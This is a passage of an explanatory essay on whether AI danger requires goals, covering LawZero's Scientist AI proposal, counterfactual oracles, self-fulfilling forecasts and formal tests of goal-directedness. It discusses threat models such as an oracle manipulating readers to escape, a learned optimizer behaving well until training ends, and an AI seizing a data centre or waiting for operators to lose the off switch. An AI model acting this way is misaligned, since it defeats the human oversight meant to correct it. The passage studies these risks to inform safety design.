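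These pauses show that leading companies can resist competitive pressure, at least for a few weeks. They are less reassuring about slow harm, because OpenAI's pauses followed incidents that the company could date and investigate. A falling water level or a gradual loss of influence might never produce such an incident. The companies also kept competing between the pauses. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, and Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September.

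Leaders of AI companies have asked for the kind of agreement that Critch's boards of directors fail to reach. An open letter titled *Pacing the Frontier* appeared in July. In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, in which he called for outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordination across the industry and cooperation between countries. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed that the pace needed controlling, while Mark Zuckerberg of Meta suggested that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary. On 29 September OpenAI, Meta, Anthropic, Google, Nvidia and xAI signed a White House accord on internal controls and outside auditors. The accord doesn't limit the pace of development, and a company that broke it would face no legal penalty.

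## How does the Scientist AI proposal answer these cases?

LawZero's Scientist AI is supposed to be safe because of how engineers train a single predictor and how they decide which of its answers to release. It does not depend on companies agreeing to slow down. In their 2025 paper, Bengio and colleagues already conceded that when several forecasts would each come true if issued, even a purely predictive AI is "effectively getting to freely choose" among them. They also warned that an AI built to maximize the long-term accuracy of its predictions might try to make the world more predictable.

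Their main remedy at the time was to train on a static dataset, so that training changes the numbers inside the model but nothing outside it. Their 2026 paper turns this into a list of requirements and adds a procedure for self-fulfilling forecasts. The procedure grew out of an older idea of asking for the forecast that would be correct if nobody read it.

### Forecasts that nobody reads

AI safety researchers call a system that can only answer questions an oracle. In *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) took as their worst case a superintelligent oracle that wants to escape and knows an answer that would get people to release it. They looked for a way to reward the oracle that would make this answer worthless to it.

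In their design, the counterfactual oracle, a random device occasionally hides an answer from everyone, which they call an erasure. An automatic system then waits for the outcome, scores the hidden answer with a proper scoring rule and gives the oracle its reward. If there is no erasure, the oracle receives a reward of zero and shuts down before anyone reads its answer. Manipulating readers therefore can't increase its reward, which depends only on answers nobody reads. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) represents the design in a causal diagram, where the incentive to manipulate readers disappears because the actual state of the world no longer affects the reward.

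If the agency that forecasts bank runs hid one forecast in a hundred and trained its program only on the hidden ones, the program would learn to forecast 0.10. That forecast would still be correct when the agency published it.

However, a counterfactual forecast is often wrong once people read it. Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small neural network to forecast the profits of 26 fictional companies. Publishing a forecast changed a company's profit to 70 per cent of what it would otherwise have been, plus 60 per cent of the forecast. For a company that would otherwise have earned 6, the correct hidden forecast was 6, but publishing it raised the profit to 7.8. The only published forecast that would have come true was 10.5, since 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 10.5 = 10.5. The network's error fell to zero on hidden forecasts but not on published ones.

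This kind of error can be useful. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) notes that people who ask an oracle about future risks want its predictions to be self-negating. In the outbreak example, a counterfactual oracle would publish a forecast of 0.8, which is more protective than the self-consistent forecast of 0.5.

The 2017 oracle acts to get its reward, so it is a restrained agent. Armstrong (2019), in *Oracles, sequence predictors, and self-confirming predictions*, found that the method also works for a simple sequence predictor with no reward to pursue. Fornasiere and colleagues credit the earlier work on oracles for their own version. During training, they would ask the predictor only how likely an event would be if the predictor gave a certain answer, and repeat the question for different answers.

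### Training towards one answer

LawZero released the new safety argument in July 2026. Its announcement, *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), calls the paper a formal safety case, but in the paper Bengio and colleagues describe their arguments as "semi-formal" because several steps rest on assumptions they can support only informally.

Training uses a fixed collection of records, which software first labels as either facts, such as measurements, or claims that somebody made. For example, "The Sun revolves around the Earth" becomes "Ptolemy wrote that the Sun revolves around the Earth", which is true. A model that learns to continue human text may also learn to imitate the aims of the people who wrote it. With the labels, the model learns to explain those aims instead.

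The engineers also choose a prior, which gives each possible explanation of the world a starting probability and favours simpler explanations. Together, the prior and the records determine a single probability for every answerable question, through Bayes' theorem. Suppose the prior gives equal weight to two theories, one in which a drug cures 80 per cent of patients and one in which it cures 40 per cent. The records contain one patient, who was cured. The odds are now two to one in favour of the first theory, and the probability that the next patient recovers is

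2/3 × 0.8 + 1/3 × 0.4 ≈ 0.67.

This calculation doesn't depend on what anyone wants to happen to the patient. Training penalizes the network only for departing from the Bayesian answer. For most real questions, the exact answer would take far too long to compute, so the network can only approximate it.

The central ban, Requirement 3.36, applies to the training objective, the rule for updating the network, and the rule for choosing among checkpoints (copies saved at different stages of training). None of these may reward, penalize, rank or select a predictor because of the consequences of deploying its answers. This holds whether engineers have observed those consequences, predicted them or merely want them.

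The predictor may still learn to forecast consequences. If engineers ask what a published forecast of 0.99 would do to depositors, training can penalize a wrong answer. But training can't penalize a correct answer for the run that publishing it would cause, or reward it for making runs easier to predict.

### Shuffling the future

Requirement 3.36 is a rule about training code. Bengio and colleagues also give a mathematical definition of consequence invariance, based on shuffling possible futures. A permitted shuffle exchanges possible worlds but leaves the past and all the prior probabilities as they were. If someone will toss a fair coin tomorrow, for example, heads and tails can change places. A predictor Q is consequence-invariant if, for every permitted shuffle σ,

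Q(y | x) = Q(σy | σx).

Here Q(y | x) is the probability the predictor assigns to y in circumstances x, and σy and σx are the statements y and x after the shuffle. A predictor that gave heads a probability of 0.6 would have to give tails 0.6 as well. The two probabilities must add up to one, so each must be 0.5.

One of the paper's examples shows how this limits steering. A marker moves one step left or right along a numbered line. The forecast probability of a move right affects the move, and any forecast between 0.25 and 0.75 becomes the actual probability. A predictor could therefore bring the marker to position 5 by forecasting a move right with probability 0.7 whenever the marker is below 5 and 0.3 whenever it is above.

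But swapping left and right is a permitted shuffle, so a consequence-invariant predictor that outputs 0.7 at position 3 must output 0.3 at position −3, where the marker would then tend to move away from 5. No such predictor can therefore bring the marker to 5 from every starting point.

Bengio and colleagues point out that this protection is incomplete because the swap leaves position 0 unchanged. A predictor could therefore move the marker to 0 from both sides and still satisfy the definition. They also admit that the requirement is hard to check from a predictor's behaviour, and leave its exact relationship to Requirement 3.36 for future work.

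The definition probably doesn't cover the bank runs either, although the paper does not discuss such a case. A country in a banking panic and a calm one are not symmetric, so no simple shuffle exchanges them. The definition therefore gives little reason to expect the predictor to be neutral between forecasts of 0.10 and 0.99. LawZero's design handles the choice between those forecasts outside the predictor.

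### How likely is a dangerous predictor?

No real training run will reach the exact Bayesian answer, so the safety argument has to cover predictors that fall short of it. A guardrail in the scaffold checks how much releasing such a predictor's answer would raise the risk of a specified harm, and withholds the answer if the increase is too large. Bengio and colleagues call a predictor dangerous if, even with the guardrail, using it would raise the risk of that harm by more than a set amount compared with releasing no answers. They measure that risk by the ideal Bayesian answer, so a hazard does not count if the records contain no evidence of it.

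To be dangerous in this sense, a predictor would usually have to underestimate the risk many times, in just the cases that matter. It would also have to do so without remembering earlier questions, because the design gives it no memory between them. The paper's main theorem is

probability that training produces a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R.

The predictors that random initialization could produce are grouped by how far they are from the Bayesian answer. R is the share of dangerous predictors in the group where that share is largest. C is the largest factor by which training can increase the share within a group. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the probability would be at most one in a million.

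Bengio, in *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, argues that agentic predictors take up an exponentially small part of the space of possible predictors. But accurate predictors are extremely rare too, and training finds them because the training signal favors them. The rarity of dangerous predictors is therefore reassuring only if no training signal separates them from harmless ones with the same error. The ban on consequence signals is meant to keep C small.

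The theorem follows from a few lines of algebra, so the argument depends on whether the two factors are small. To suggest how small R could be, Bengio and colleagues imagine a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot. In their example, severe harm occurs only if the guardrail misses 100 dangerous turns in the conversations of each of 100 users. If one predictor in 100 makes any given mistake, and the mistakes are independent, only one predictor in 10^20,000 makes all 10,000.

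The theorem doesn't assume independence, but the example is much less reassuring without it. A predictor that mistook one form of emotional dependence for contentment could make all 10,000 mistakes for the same reason. If one in a thousand predictors with similar error had this flaw, R would be at least one in a thousand, however many turns the harm took.

Nobody can currently calculate C or R. Bengio and colleagues propose searching for dangerous predictors among those with similar error. Finding many would refute the claim that R is small, but finding none would not prove it.

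They also have to assume that the guardrail would be good enough if the predictor were perfect. That assumption could fail if answers that are each acceptable add up to a serious harm. Suppose each answer adds 0.01 to the natural logarithm of the odds of harm, too little to trigger the guardrail. If these effects add up, 500 answers multiply the odds by e⁵, or about 148, and a risk of one in 10,000 becomes about 1.5 per cent. The hundred companies that shared an underground water source had a similar problem, because one more pump hardly changes the chance that the water will run out.

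*Underspecification of Oracle AI*, an essay on oracles of all kinds, makes a more general criticism. It argues that an oracle that ignores the effects of its own predictions would be ideal for safety but is unlikely to arise by default, and that nobody knows how to structure training to make one more likely. Hudson also worried that a model trained only on old records might still take account of its own influence once people used it. LawZero's design answers part of this criticism because the predictor never has to choose between self-fulfilling forecasts.

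### Back to the bank

Before the scaffold publishes a forecast of bank runs, it uses the predictor to estimate what would happen if it published each of a range of values. It treats each publication as an intervention, meaning that something outside the model sets the value. Someone who hears that a respected agency has forecast 0.99 may conclude that the bank was already in trouble. Treating the forecast as an intervention rules out that inference, so the estimates reflect only the effects of publishing it.

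The scaffold then looks for values of q that satisfy the paper's consistency condition (its Definition 3.41), which for the bank is

q = Q(run | do(publish q)),

where "do" marks the intervention. Solving this gives the same three fixed points as before, 0.10, 0.463 and 0.99. But each question the predictor has to answer now has only one correct answer. If the scaffold asks what would happen if it published 0.99, the answer is 0.99, and if it asks about 0.50, the answer is 0.545. The predictor supplies the whole response curve without picking a point on it.

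The scaffold picks the fixed point, and under Requirement 5.19 it must use explicit, audited criteria. Bengio and colleagues give the example of preferring the fixed point with the lower predicted probability of harm, which here is 0.10. The guardrail would probably block the other two. Compared with publishing nothing, a forecast of 0.99 raises the log-odds of a run by 6.8 and a forecast of 0.463 raises them by about 2, while a forecast of 0.10 leaves them unchanged.

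If no forecast is consistent, the scaffold can publish the one that comes closest. For the bridge where drivers avoid a predicted jam, that is a 0.5 probability of a jam. This forecast keeps every driver away, so no jam forms and the forecast is off by 0.5.

In theory this solves the bank run, but the predictor would need to know how depositors would react to forecasts that no agency has ever published. Fornasiere and colleagues say that evaluating such questions accurately is an open problem. Bengio and colleagues suggest setting up small artificial situations in which forecasts affect outcomes and adding the results to the training data. It isn't obvious that what the predictor learns from these would apply to a bank panic.

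Someone also needs to have listed bank runs among the harms to avoid. Requirement 5.19 permits the safe choice but doesn't make it mandatory. A scaffold that ranked forecasts only by consistency would rank all three equally.

Fornasiere and colleagues mention a different rule, choosing a forecast without regard to its consequences, for example by picking the one that "commits the least about the future". On a natural reading, that is the forecast closest to one half. The agency would then publish 0.463, and 463 banks in every 1,000 would have runs instead of 100. In this case, ignoring the consequences does much more damage than considering them.

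The rule in the 2026 paper avoids this damage by giving the scaffold a preference for fewer bank runs. Bengio and colleagues accept that the guarded system is deliberately sensitive to consequences, but argue that this is safe because the preference is in ordinary code that people can read rather than hidden in the predictor. So the claim to be goal-free applies to the predictor but no longer to the system that publishes the forecasts.

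The guardrail also depends on the assumption that saying nothing is the cautious choice. This is doubtful for warnings, since silence about the outbreak leaves an 80 per cent chance that the schools will close. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that such cases need separate analysis. One possibility is to publish instead the probability that the schools would close if the health office announced nothing. That probability is 80 per cent, and it remains correct even if people hear it and take precautions.

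### How a forecast's effects could still return

The requirements work best for a single agency with one audited scaffold. The earlier examples included other ways for the effects of forecasts to influence which forecasts people hear next.

| Route | Under the requirements |
|---|---|
| Feedback within one training run | Forbidden |
| Choosing checkpoints by their results in use | Forbidden |
| Choosing among self-fulfilling forecasts | Permitted, by audited criteria |
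| Later datasets that record earlier effects | Permitted |
| Replacing products that fared badly | Unclear |
| Several predictors interacting | Left open |

The entry on replacing products is an inference from the paper's wording. Bengio and colleagues address the other five directly.

The ban on feedback rules out reinforcement learning on live forecasts, which would have pushed the bank agency towards 0.99. The ban on choosing checkpoints by results also stops a company from trying two saved copies of a predictor on the public and keeping the one with the better track record. Doing so would break Requirement 3.36 even if both copies had learned only from old records. The company could still compare the copies on those old records.

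A fixed dataset goes out of date, so a company will need to train new predictors from time to time. It may then add records of what happened after the last predictor went into use, as long as it labels them like any others. Forecasts can therefore still influence later predictors, as they did when the agency kept copying the latest frequency of bank runs.

A Scientist AI should handle this better than that agency did. If the new records include the published forecasts, the predictor can learn how depositors respond to them, not just how often banks have runs. It also keeps the old records, so in the cancer example it could compare records from before and after the policy change and learn that patients with fast-growing tumours had done better with radiotherapy.

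However, old records would not help with the oxygen machine if it had improved and doctors still withheld it from transplant patients. A human scientist might propose a trial. Fornasiere and colleagues write that the Scientist AI has no drive to settle such questions by intervening in the world, so a person would have to notice the gap in the evidence and ask about it.

Demski described a slow drift in which someone who follows the machine's predictions becomes more and more regular. This drift could also continue from one dataset to the next, even if every version of the predictor described the records honestly. The safety theorem would not rule this out, because it compares each predictor with the Bayesian answer for that predictor's own data. Bengio and colleagues assume that nobody has selected the data to steer the outcome, but the drift could happen without anyone doing so.

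A company that withdraws a finished product because of its results and trains another from scratch seems to fall outside requirement 3.36, which applies to the rules "used by the training process". But in their introduction, Bengio and colleagues describe a process in which deployment outcomes do not "shape the selection of future Predictors", which would cover this case. Neither wording binds customers who switch to a different supplier. A strict ban on selecting products by their results would also be odd, since it would forbid a company from withdrawing a predictor for causing bank runs.

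The design does weaken this route by leaving less variety to select from. If every company used the same data and the same cautious scaffold, none would publish 0.99. But companies may write different scaffolds. Suppose one company's scaffold chooses the safest consistent forecast and another's chooses the most certain, because customers like clear answers. Both criteria are explicit. The second company publishes 0.99 and builds a better record, so customers who compare records will move to it, as they did in the 10,000 towns. Auditors could prevent this only by judging whether a criterion is safe, not just checking that the company has written it down.

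Selection could also weaken the safety bound. Suppose each training run has at most a one-in-a-million chance of producing a dangerous predictor, and the industry does 1,000 runs. The chance that at least one predictor is dangerous may then be as high as one in 1,000. If customers happened to prefer the dangerous one, the bound on the risk from the predictor they chose would be one in 1,000 rather than one in a million.

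Armstrong and O'Rourke had already noticed that a second oracle can undo the protection of the first. If an erasure hides the first oracle's answer and people put the same question to a second oracle, the first will forecast a world in which people have read the second's answer and may be influenced by it. They therefore warned against asking again after an erasure. *Underspecification of Oracle AI* also lists interactions between oracles among the factors that determine how safe a counterfactual oracle is.

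The bank example shows how two careful systems could fail together. Suppose two agencies forecast runs at the same banks, and depositors respond to the average of the two forecasts. If the first agency publishes 0.99, the second agency's forecast can match the outcome only if it is also 0.99. Publishing 0.10 would lower the average to 0.545, but about 65 per cent of the banks would still have runs, so the forecast would be badly wrong. The second agency's guardrail would not block 0.99 either, because publishing it would not add to the risk. If the agency stayed silent, depositors would hear only the first forecast, and 99 per cent of the banks would still have runs.

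If the first agency publishes 0.10 instead, the second agency's only consistent forecast is 0.10. The second agency's preference for safe forecasts makes no difference in either case, because the first agency's forecast has already determined which forecast is consistent. The first agency may have used an old program that has no scaffold. The two agencies could avoid the panic by choosing their forecasts together, but the requirements don't include this.

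## Are these processes goal-directed after all?

Someone who believes that danger requires goals can accept the facts about drug resistance and bank runs but argue that the processes behind them have goals. Whether they do depends on what it takes to have a goal, and philosophers and computer scientists have proposed several tests.

### Predicting by purpose

The American philosopher Daniel Dennett proposed a very generous test of whether something has beliefs. *True Believers* (1981) describes three ways of predicting what a thing will do. A cook who knows what will happen to a pot left on the stove relies on physics. Someone who expects an alarm clock to ring at seven relies on its design, and doesn't need to know whether it runs on a spring or a battery. The third way, called the intentional stance, is to treat the thing as a rational agent. We work out what it ought to believe and want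 in its position, then predict that it will do whatever serves those wants. On his view, anything whose behaviour this method predicts reliably and in detail really has beliefs. *Precis of the intentional stance* (1988) adds that this is true of such a system "whatever its innards".

The method works on people and chess computers, and to some extent on much simpler things. Dennett recalls an electrician who told him that lightning always wants to find the best way to the ground, but sometimes gets tricked into taking the second best.

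The method also works on barnyard grass. If we suppose that the weed wants to look like rice, we can predict, without knowing anything about its genes, that it would develop purple stems if farmers switched to a purple-stemmed rice. Dennett accepts this use of the method. *Evolution, Teleology, Intentionality* (Dennett, 1993) argues that explaining a trait by its advantages and explaining an action by a person's wishes are the same sort of explanation.

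If natural selection has goals in this sense, drug resistance no longer counts against reading C, the claim that nothing steers towards harm without a goal. But the same test then applies to AI. In the 10,000 towns, the process as a whole behaves as if it had the goal of making forecasts nearly certain, although each version of the predictor only publishes the frequency of runs in its records. Reading both versions' code would not reveal that goal, because it depends on how the company reassigns towns and how depositors react. "Goal-free" would then describe a whole deployment, so nobody could establish it by inspecting one AI system. LawZero could build exactly the predictor it has in mind and still not know whether its deployment was goal-free.

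The intentional stance may also fit selection poorly. Von Bülow (2014), in *Natural Selection and Dennett's Stances*, objects that attributing beliefs to selection adds nothing to the explanation, since "Mother Nature" simply does what she wants to do. We can bluff an agent because its actions depend on what it believes, but we can't bluff selection, which has no beliefs. A burglar who mistakes a dummy alarm for a real one will leave the house alone, whereas a dummy antibiotic has no effect on bacteria.

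*Grokking the Intentional Stance* recommends asking how much sense it makes to treat an AI system as an agent, given what we know about it, instead of arguing about whether it is one. Some researchers have tried to measure how much sense this makes.

### Agents and devices

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, compare two kinds of description of the same behaviour. A device description lists how the system responds to each input. An agent description names a goal and assumes that the system usually takes the best available step towards it. The observer starts by giving the two kinds equal odds and then applies Bayes' theorem:

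probability of an agent = A / (A + D)

Here A is the probability of the behaviour under the agent descriptions taken together, and D is its probability under the device descriptions.

The researchers tried this on a triangle moving around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. The possible goals were the balloons, and the possible devices reacted only to the square in front and the last move. When the triangle went straight to the magenta balloon, the odds were about 940 to one in favour of an agent. When it ran in circles, they were hundreds of millions to one in favour of a device. The odds still favoured an agent when the triangle took 66 steps to reach the blue balloon, although 36 would have been enough.

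The result depends on which descriptions the observer has and how long they are. The thermostat is a borderline case, because "start heating when the room is cold" and "keep the room at the set temperature" are about equally short. One of the networks in AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, also just reacts to its input, but saying that it wants to win is far shorter than listing all its internal numbers.

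Whether an observer should judge a population under selection to be an agent depends on which other explanations she considers. Suppose she examines ten fields, each planted with one of four crops, and finds that the weeds in every field resemble that field's crop. If the only alternative to an agent that she considers is a device that produces one of four forms at random, the probability of this result under that alternative is about one in a million. An agent that achieves the resemblance nine times out of ten would produce the result with probability 0.9 to the power of 10, or about 0.35. The odds are then about 366,000 to one in favour of an agent. If she also considers a device that keeps whatever the weeders overlook, as natural selection does, with the same success rate as the agent, and gives the two devices equal weight, the odds drop to about two to one. So she should conclude that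 the weeds are agents if she has never heard of natural selection, but should be unsure if she has.

A single bank agency is more clearly a device. The rule "publish the last frequency observed" predicts the agency's forecasts exactly, both when they fall from 0.45 to 0.10 and when they climb from 0.48 to 0.99, whereas a desire for bank runs would explain only the climb.

### What if its actions had different effects?

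*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines agents as systems that would change their behaviour if their actions affected the world in a different way. By this definition, a plumber who plugs a pipe is an agent, because he would fetch a bigger plug if the pipe were wider. A rock that happens to fit the pipe stops the water just as well, but it isn't an agent because it would stay the same if the pipe were wider.

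In their example, a mouse starts in the middle of three squares. The cheese is in the right-hand square with probability 0.9 and otherwise in the left. The floor is icy, so the mouse ends up where it meant to go only 75 per cent of the time. If it tries to go right, it gets the cheese with probability

0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7,

and if it tries to go left, with probability 0.3. Now let the experimenters change the ice so that the mouse slips the wrong way 75 per cent of the time. The two figures swap, and a mouse that learns this from repeated trials will start heading left. Kenton and colleagues also check that the mouse stops adapting once its movements make no difference to whether it gets the cheese.

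A finished thermostat fails the test. If someone alters the heater so that it cools the room, the thermostat will still switch it on when the room is cold. But the designers would have built a different thermostat if heaters worked that way, so the thermostat and the process that created it together count as an agent. The same is true of most programs that learned by trial and error and then stopped learning. An engineer who tested only the finished program could therefore classify a dangerous program as a non-agent.

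A population under selection seems to pass the test. If farmers began to pull up the plants that looked like rice and spare the others, no single plant would change, but over generations the weeds would come to look less like rice. If farmers stopped weeding by eye, this selection on appearance would end. Alchian's travellers pass for the same reason, since the traffic out of Chicago shifts when the petrol stations move. This conclusion is less certain than the one about the mouse. Kenton and colleagues' proof that their method gives correct results assumes, among other things, that agents always choose what is best for them. Selection doesn't guarantee that, and can even drive a population to extinction.

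A predictor that engineers train only once fails the test, but if they retrain it regularly, its forecasts come to depend on how people react to them. Kenton and colleagues discuss a similar case, a recommender designed to maximize the clicks predicted by a model of the user. Earlier researchers had judged this design safe because real clicks don't count towards the recommender's reward. But if engineers build the user model from past users' data, a change in how people react to recommendations changes the model, which in turn changes the recommendations. Kenton and colleagues think we can interpret this as goal-directed influence on the users.

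That interpretation seems hasty for the bank agency. Suppose we recorded how many banks had runs in each round and replayed the record to a second copy of the agency's program, whose forecasts nobody read. If both copies started with the same forecast, they would go on to make the same forecasts in every round, because ordinary retraining uses only the outcomes. A program trained by reinforcement learning would behave differently in the replay, because its forecasts would no longer affect the outcomes.

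Kenton and colleagues also show how two parts of a system can together have a goal that someone examining only one part would miss. In a common design for learning programs, a "critic" predicts how much reward each action will bring, and an "actor" takes the action with the highest prediction. The critic only has to predict accurately, and the actor only has to act on those predictions. Someone who treated the critic as the only agent would wrongly conclude that the program isn't trying to affect the world, when in fact the two parts together pursue the reward. A goal-free predictor has the critic's role when its scaffold carries out whichever plan has the best predicted outcome.

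### A score for goal-directedness

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, measure how much better we can predict a system's behaviour by assuming that it has a certain goal than by guessing at random. They allow for mistakes, so a clumsy system can still have a positive score. Suppose the cheese is equally likely to be on the left or the right, and a mouse that can smell it goes the right way 80 per cent of the time. Its score for wanting cheese is

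0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2 − ln 0.5 ≈ 0.19.

A mouse that always went towards the cheese would score ln 2, or about 0.69, and one that moved at random would score zero. A mouse that always avoided the cheese would also score 0.69, because its behaviour is just as unlikely to be an accident. In tests on a small grid, the score for the true goal fell as the target area grew, because reaching an easy target is weaker evidence of aiming for it.

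By this score, selection in the towns example has predictability as a goal, but not bank runs. Suppose there are many countries. In half of them the low and high fixed points are 0.10 and 0.99, as before, and in the other half they are 0.01 and 0.90. Selection spreads the high version in the first group and the low version in the second. If we score it on which version takes over, it gets the full 0.69 for seeking predictability, because it favours the more certain forecast every time. It scores zero for seeking bank runs, because it spreads them in one half of the countries and calm in the other.

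For a single predictor, the score depends on what happens to its answers. MacDermott and colleagues prove that nothing can score above zero for an outcome it can't affect. A predictor whose answers nobody reads therefore scores zero for every outcome outside it, whatever it would do once people began to act on its answers. They warn that a lack of evidence for a goal does not mean there is no goal. The score also depends on which outcomes we choose to measure. Any program that always gives the same output for the same input is perfectly goal-directed towards its own output, so scoring a language model on the text it writes would tell us little.

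Gardner and Baulin (2025), in *Is the 'Agent' Paradigm a Limiting Framework for Next-Generation Intelligent Systems?*, are sceptical of attempts to settle which systems are goal-directed. They note that broad formal definitions of an agent can include thermostats and even soap bubbles, and they regard beliefs and goals as an interpretation that people put on the mathematics. That may be right, but the tests still detect differences in behaviour that matter for safety. A system that adapts when we change the effects of its actions is harder to stop than one that doesn't.

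### Is the difference only a label?

One critic of the 2025 Scientist AI paper doubted its contrast between a chess engine and a classifier. Engineers can easily train a classifier to rate chess moves by quality, and if someone plays the top-rated moves, the classifier has become a chess player. The critic argued that the model itself stays the same and only the label on its output changes, from "classification" to "move".

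There is also now a rule that turns ratings into moves. If a robot arm plays the move with the highest rating, the preference for winning is in the arm's code, so this is another scaffold with a goal. But the critic's point is a serious problem for anyone who wants to certify the network alone. If we scored the network on who wins the game, it would get zero when its ratings went into a drawer and a high score when they controlled the arm.

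A defender of the proposal replied that an agent's outputs have to depend on what people will do with them, while a truthful predictor's do not. Suppose the person playing White announces that she will always play the move with the lowest rating. A truthful classifier gives the same ratings as before, and White loses. A program with the goal of making White win would give the best move the lowest rating.

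This reply seems right, and the difference it identifies does not depend on labels. With consequence invariance, LawZero tries to turn this difference into a requirement. The reply works less well for performative predictions, and the defender explicitly set self-fulfilling prophecies aside.

### Whose goals do the harm?

One could also grant that selection has no goal but argue that the harm always comes about through the actions of something that has one. *Formal approaches to a definition of agents* (2017) counts all living organisms, including bacteria, as agents. On that view, billions of bacteria, each an agent trying to survive, produce drug resistance.

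Resistant and susceptible bacteria have the same goal, if they have one at all, so a goal can't explain why the resistant ones replace the susceptible ones. Ofria's digital organisms are even harder to count as agents, and they still got past his tests.

The argument is stronger when the goals belong to people. Depositors want their savings, managers want profits, and many of GPT-4o's users wanted to keep a companion. Without those goals there would have been no bank runs, cartel prices or protests. But none of these people were aiming at the harm, and people would still have such goals if every AI system were goal-free. If danger requires only a goal somewhere, almost any use of AI meets that condition, and removing the AI's goals does not remove the danger. The argument therefore supports a weak form of reading C but counts against reading B, the claim that a world of goal-free AI is safe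 from this kind of danger.

Selection can also create things with goals, as when evolution, which does not plan, produced animals that do. In 2019 the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger and his colleagues described how AI training could do the same. Training searches through possible programs for one that scores well. The program it finds may itself search through possible actions for the one that best serves some objective. Researchers call such a program a learned optimizer, or mesa-optimizer. Its objective may differ from the one its trainers used, just as people use contraception although evolution selected their ancestors for having children.

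Training is more likely to produce a learned optimizer when the task varies a lot. A program that has to get through a million different mazes could store a route for each, but a procedure that searches for a route takes far less space and works on new mazes. Hubinger and colleagues were particularly worried about a learned optimizer that understands it is in training, because it might behave well until training is over so that the trainers don't change its objective.

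If selection leads to catastrophe in this way, reading A still holds, because the danger comes from a single AI system with a goal. This covers a predictor that has come to prefer predictable outcomes through reinforcement learning, and any planner that emerges from competition between companies. It does not cover the towns, where neither version ever acquires a goal, or the weeds in the paddy, which do not plan.

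Selection may also give goals to AI that started without them. A company might start with harmless predictors and spend years keeping the most successful variants. If one variant had a goal and did well, the company would probably keep it. Inspecting the original predictors would give no warning of this.

### Selection compared with planning

The remaining defence is that selection, although it steers without a goal, steers too blindly to cause the worst disasters. Dennett says that selection can only filter the variants that happen to arise, and he agrees with the biologist Richard Lewontin that it involves no foresight. A planner can try out an action in its model of the world before taking it, whereas selection can operate only after some variant has taken the action and fared well or badly.

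This matters a great deal when there is only one chance. Suppose that seizing control of a data centre takes twenty choices between two options, and only the complete correct sequence has any effect. A planner with an accurate model can test all 1,048,576 possible sequences in the model and then act once. Selection can't build up the sequence gradually, because nineteen correct choices have no more effect than none. A variant that guesses has about a one-in-a-million chance of success, and if the first failure leads the operators to shut everything down, there is no second attempt.

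Selection among predictors is also limited by its inability to trade a loss now for a later gain. Suppose a third version of the bank predictor would make itself indispensable to its towns after fifty rounds, but until then its average loss is 0.1 higher than the low version's. Over fifty rounds, its odds relative to the low version fall by a factor of e⁵, or about 148. If it started in 100 towns, it would be down to fewer than one before the benefit arrived. Selection can still favor a later gain when the period of loss is shorter, as it did in the prisoner's dilemma that Krueger and colleagues set their programs.

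A planner can also wait for an opportunity, such as the one day when its operators can't reach the off switch. If no such day has ever occurred, selection can't have favoured variants that were ready for it. Selection can produce behaviour that depends on circumstances, but only if those circumstances recur, as Ofria's test did for his organisms. A program could still respond harmfully to a new situation by accident, as a person can be allergic to a drug that none of their ancestors took, but it is very unlikely to hit on the right twenty steps for seizing a data centre that way.

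These limits rule out much of what people fear from a rogue AI, such as a secret plan that works at the first attempt. They also give people more warning than they would get from a competent conspirator, who would avoid leaving a visible trend. In the towns, anyone who counts bank runs can see them becoming more common long before most banks have one.

But selection can lead to an irreversible disaster that has never happened before if every step towards it brings an immediate benefit. Companies that share an underground water source can empty it without ever having done so before, because each new pump is profitable for its owner. Dennett mentions a parasitic worm that castrates the snails it lives in. If the snails don't adapt, the worms may wipe out their hosts and therefore themselves, or the two species may continue in a fairly stable cycle. Natural selection doesn't guarantee the better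 outcome. Companies could gradually give up human oversight in the same way, since each reduction saves money at the time and the last one may be impossible to undo.

Dennett also doubts that selection and planning differ in more than degree. He points out that some engineers adopt whatever solution happens to occur to them. Software makes the difference smaller still, because variants can compete in a simulation, where a data centre can be breached a thousand times in an afternoon. A security company might legitimately do this, keeping the most successful simulated intruders to test its defences. Selection could then prepare a program for an event that had never happened in the real world. By that stage the intruders would probably be learned optimizers, since a program that has to break into many different systems gains more from searching for a way in than from repeating a fixed routine.
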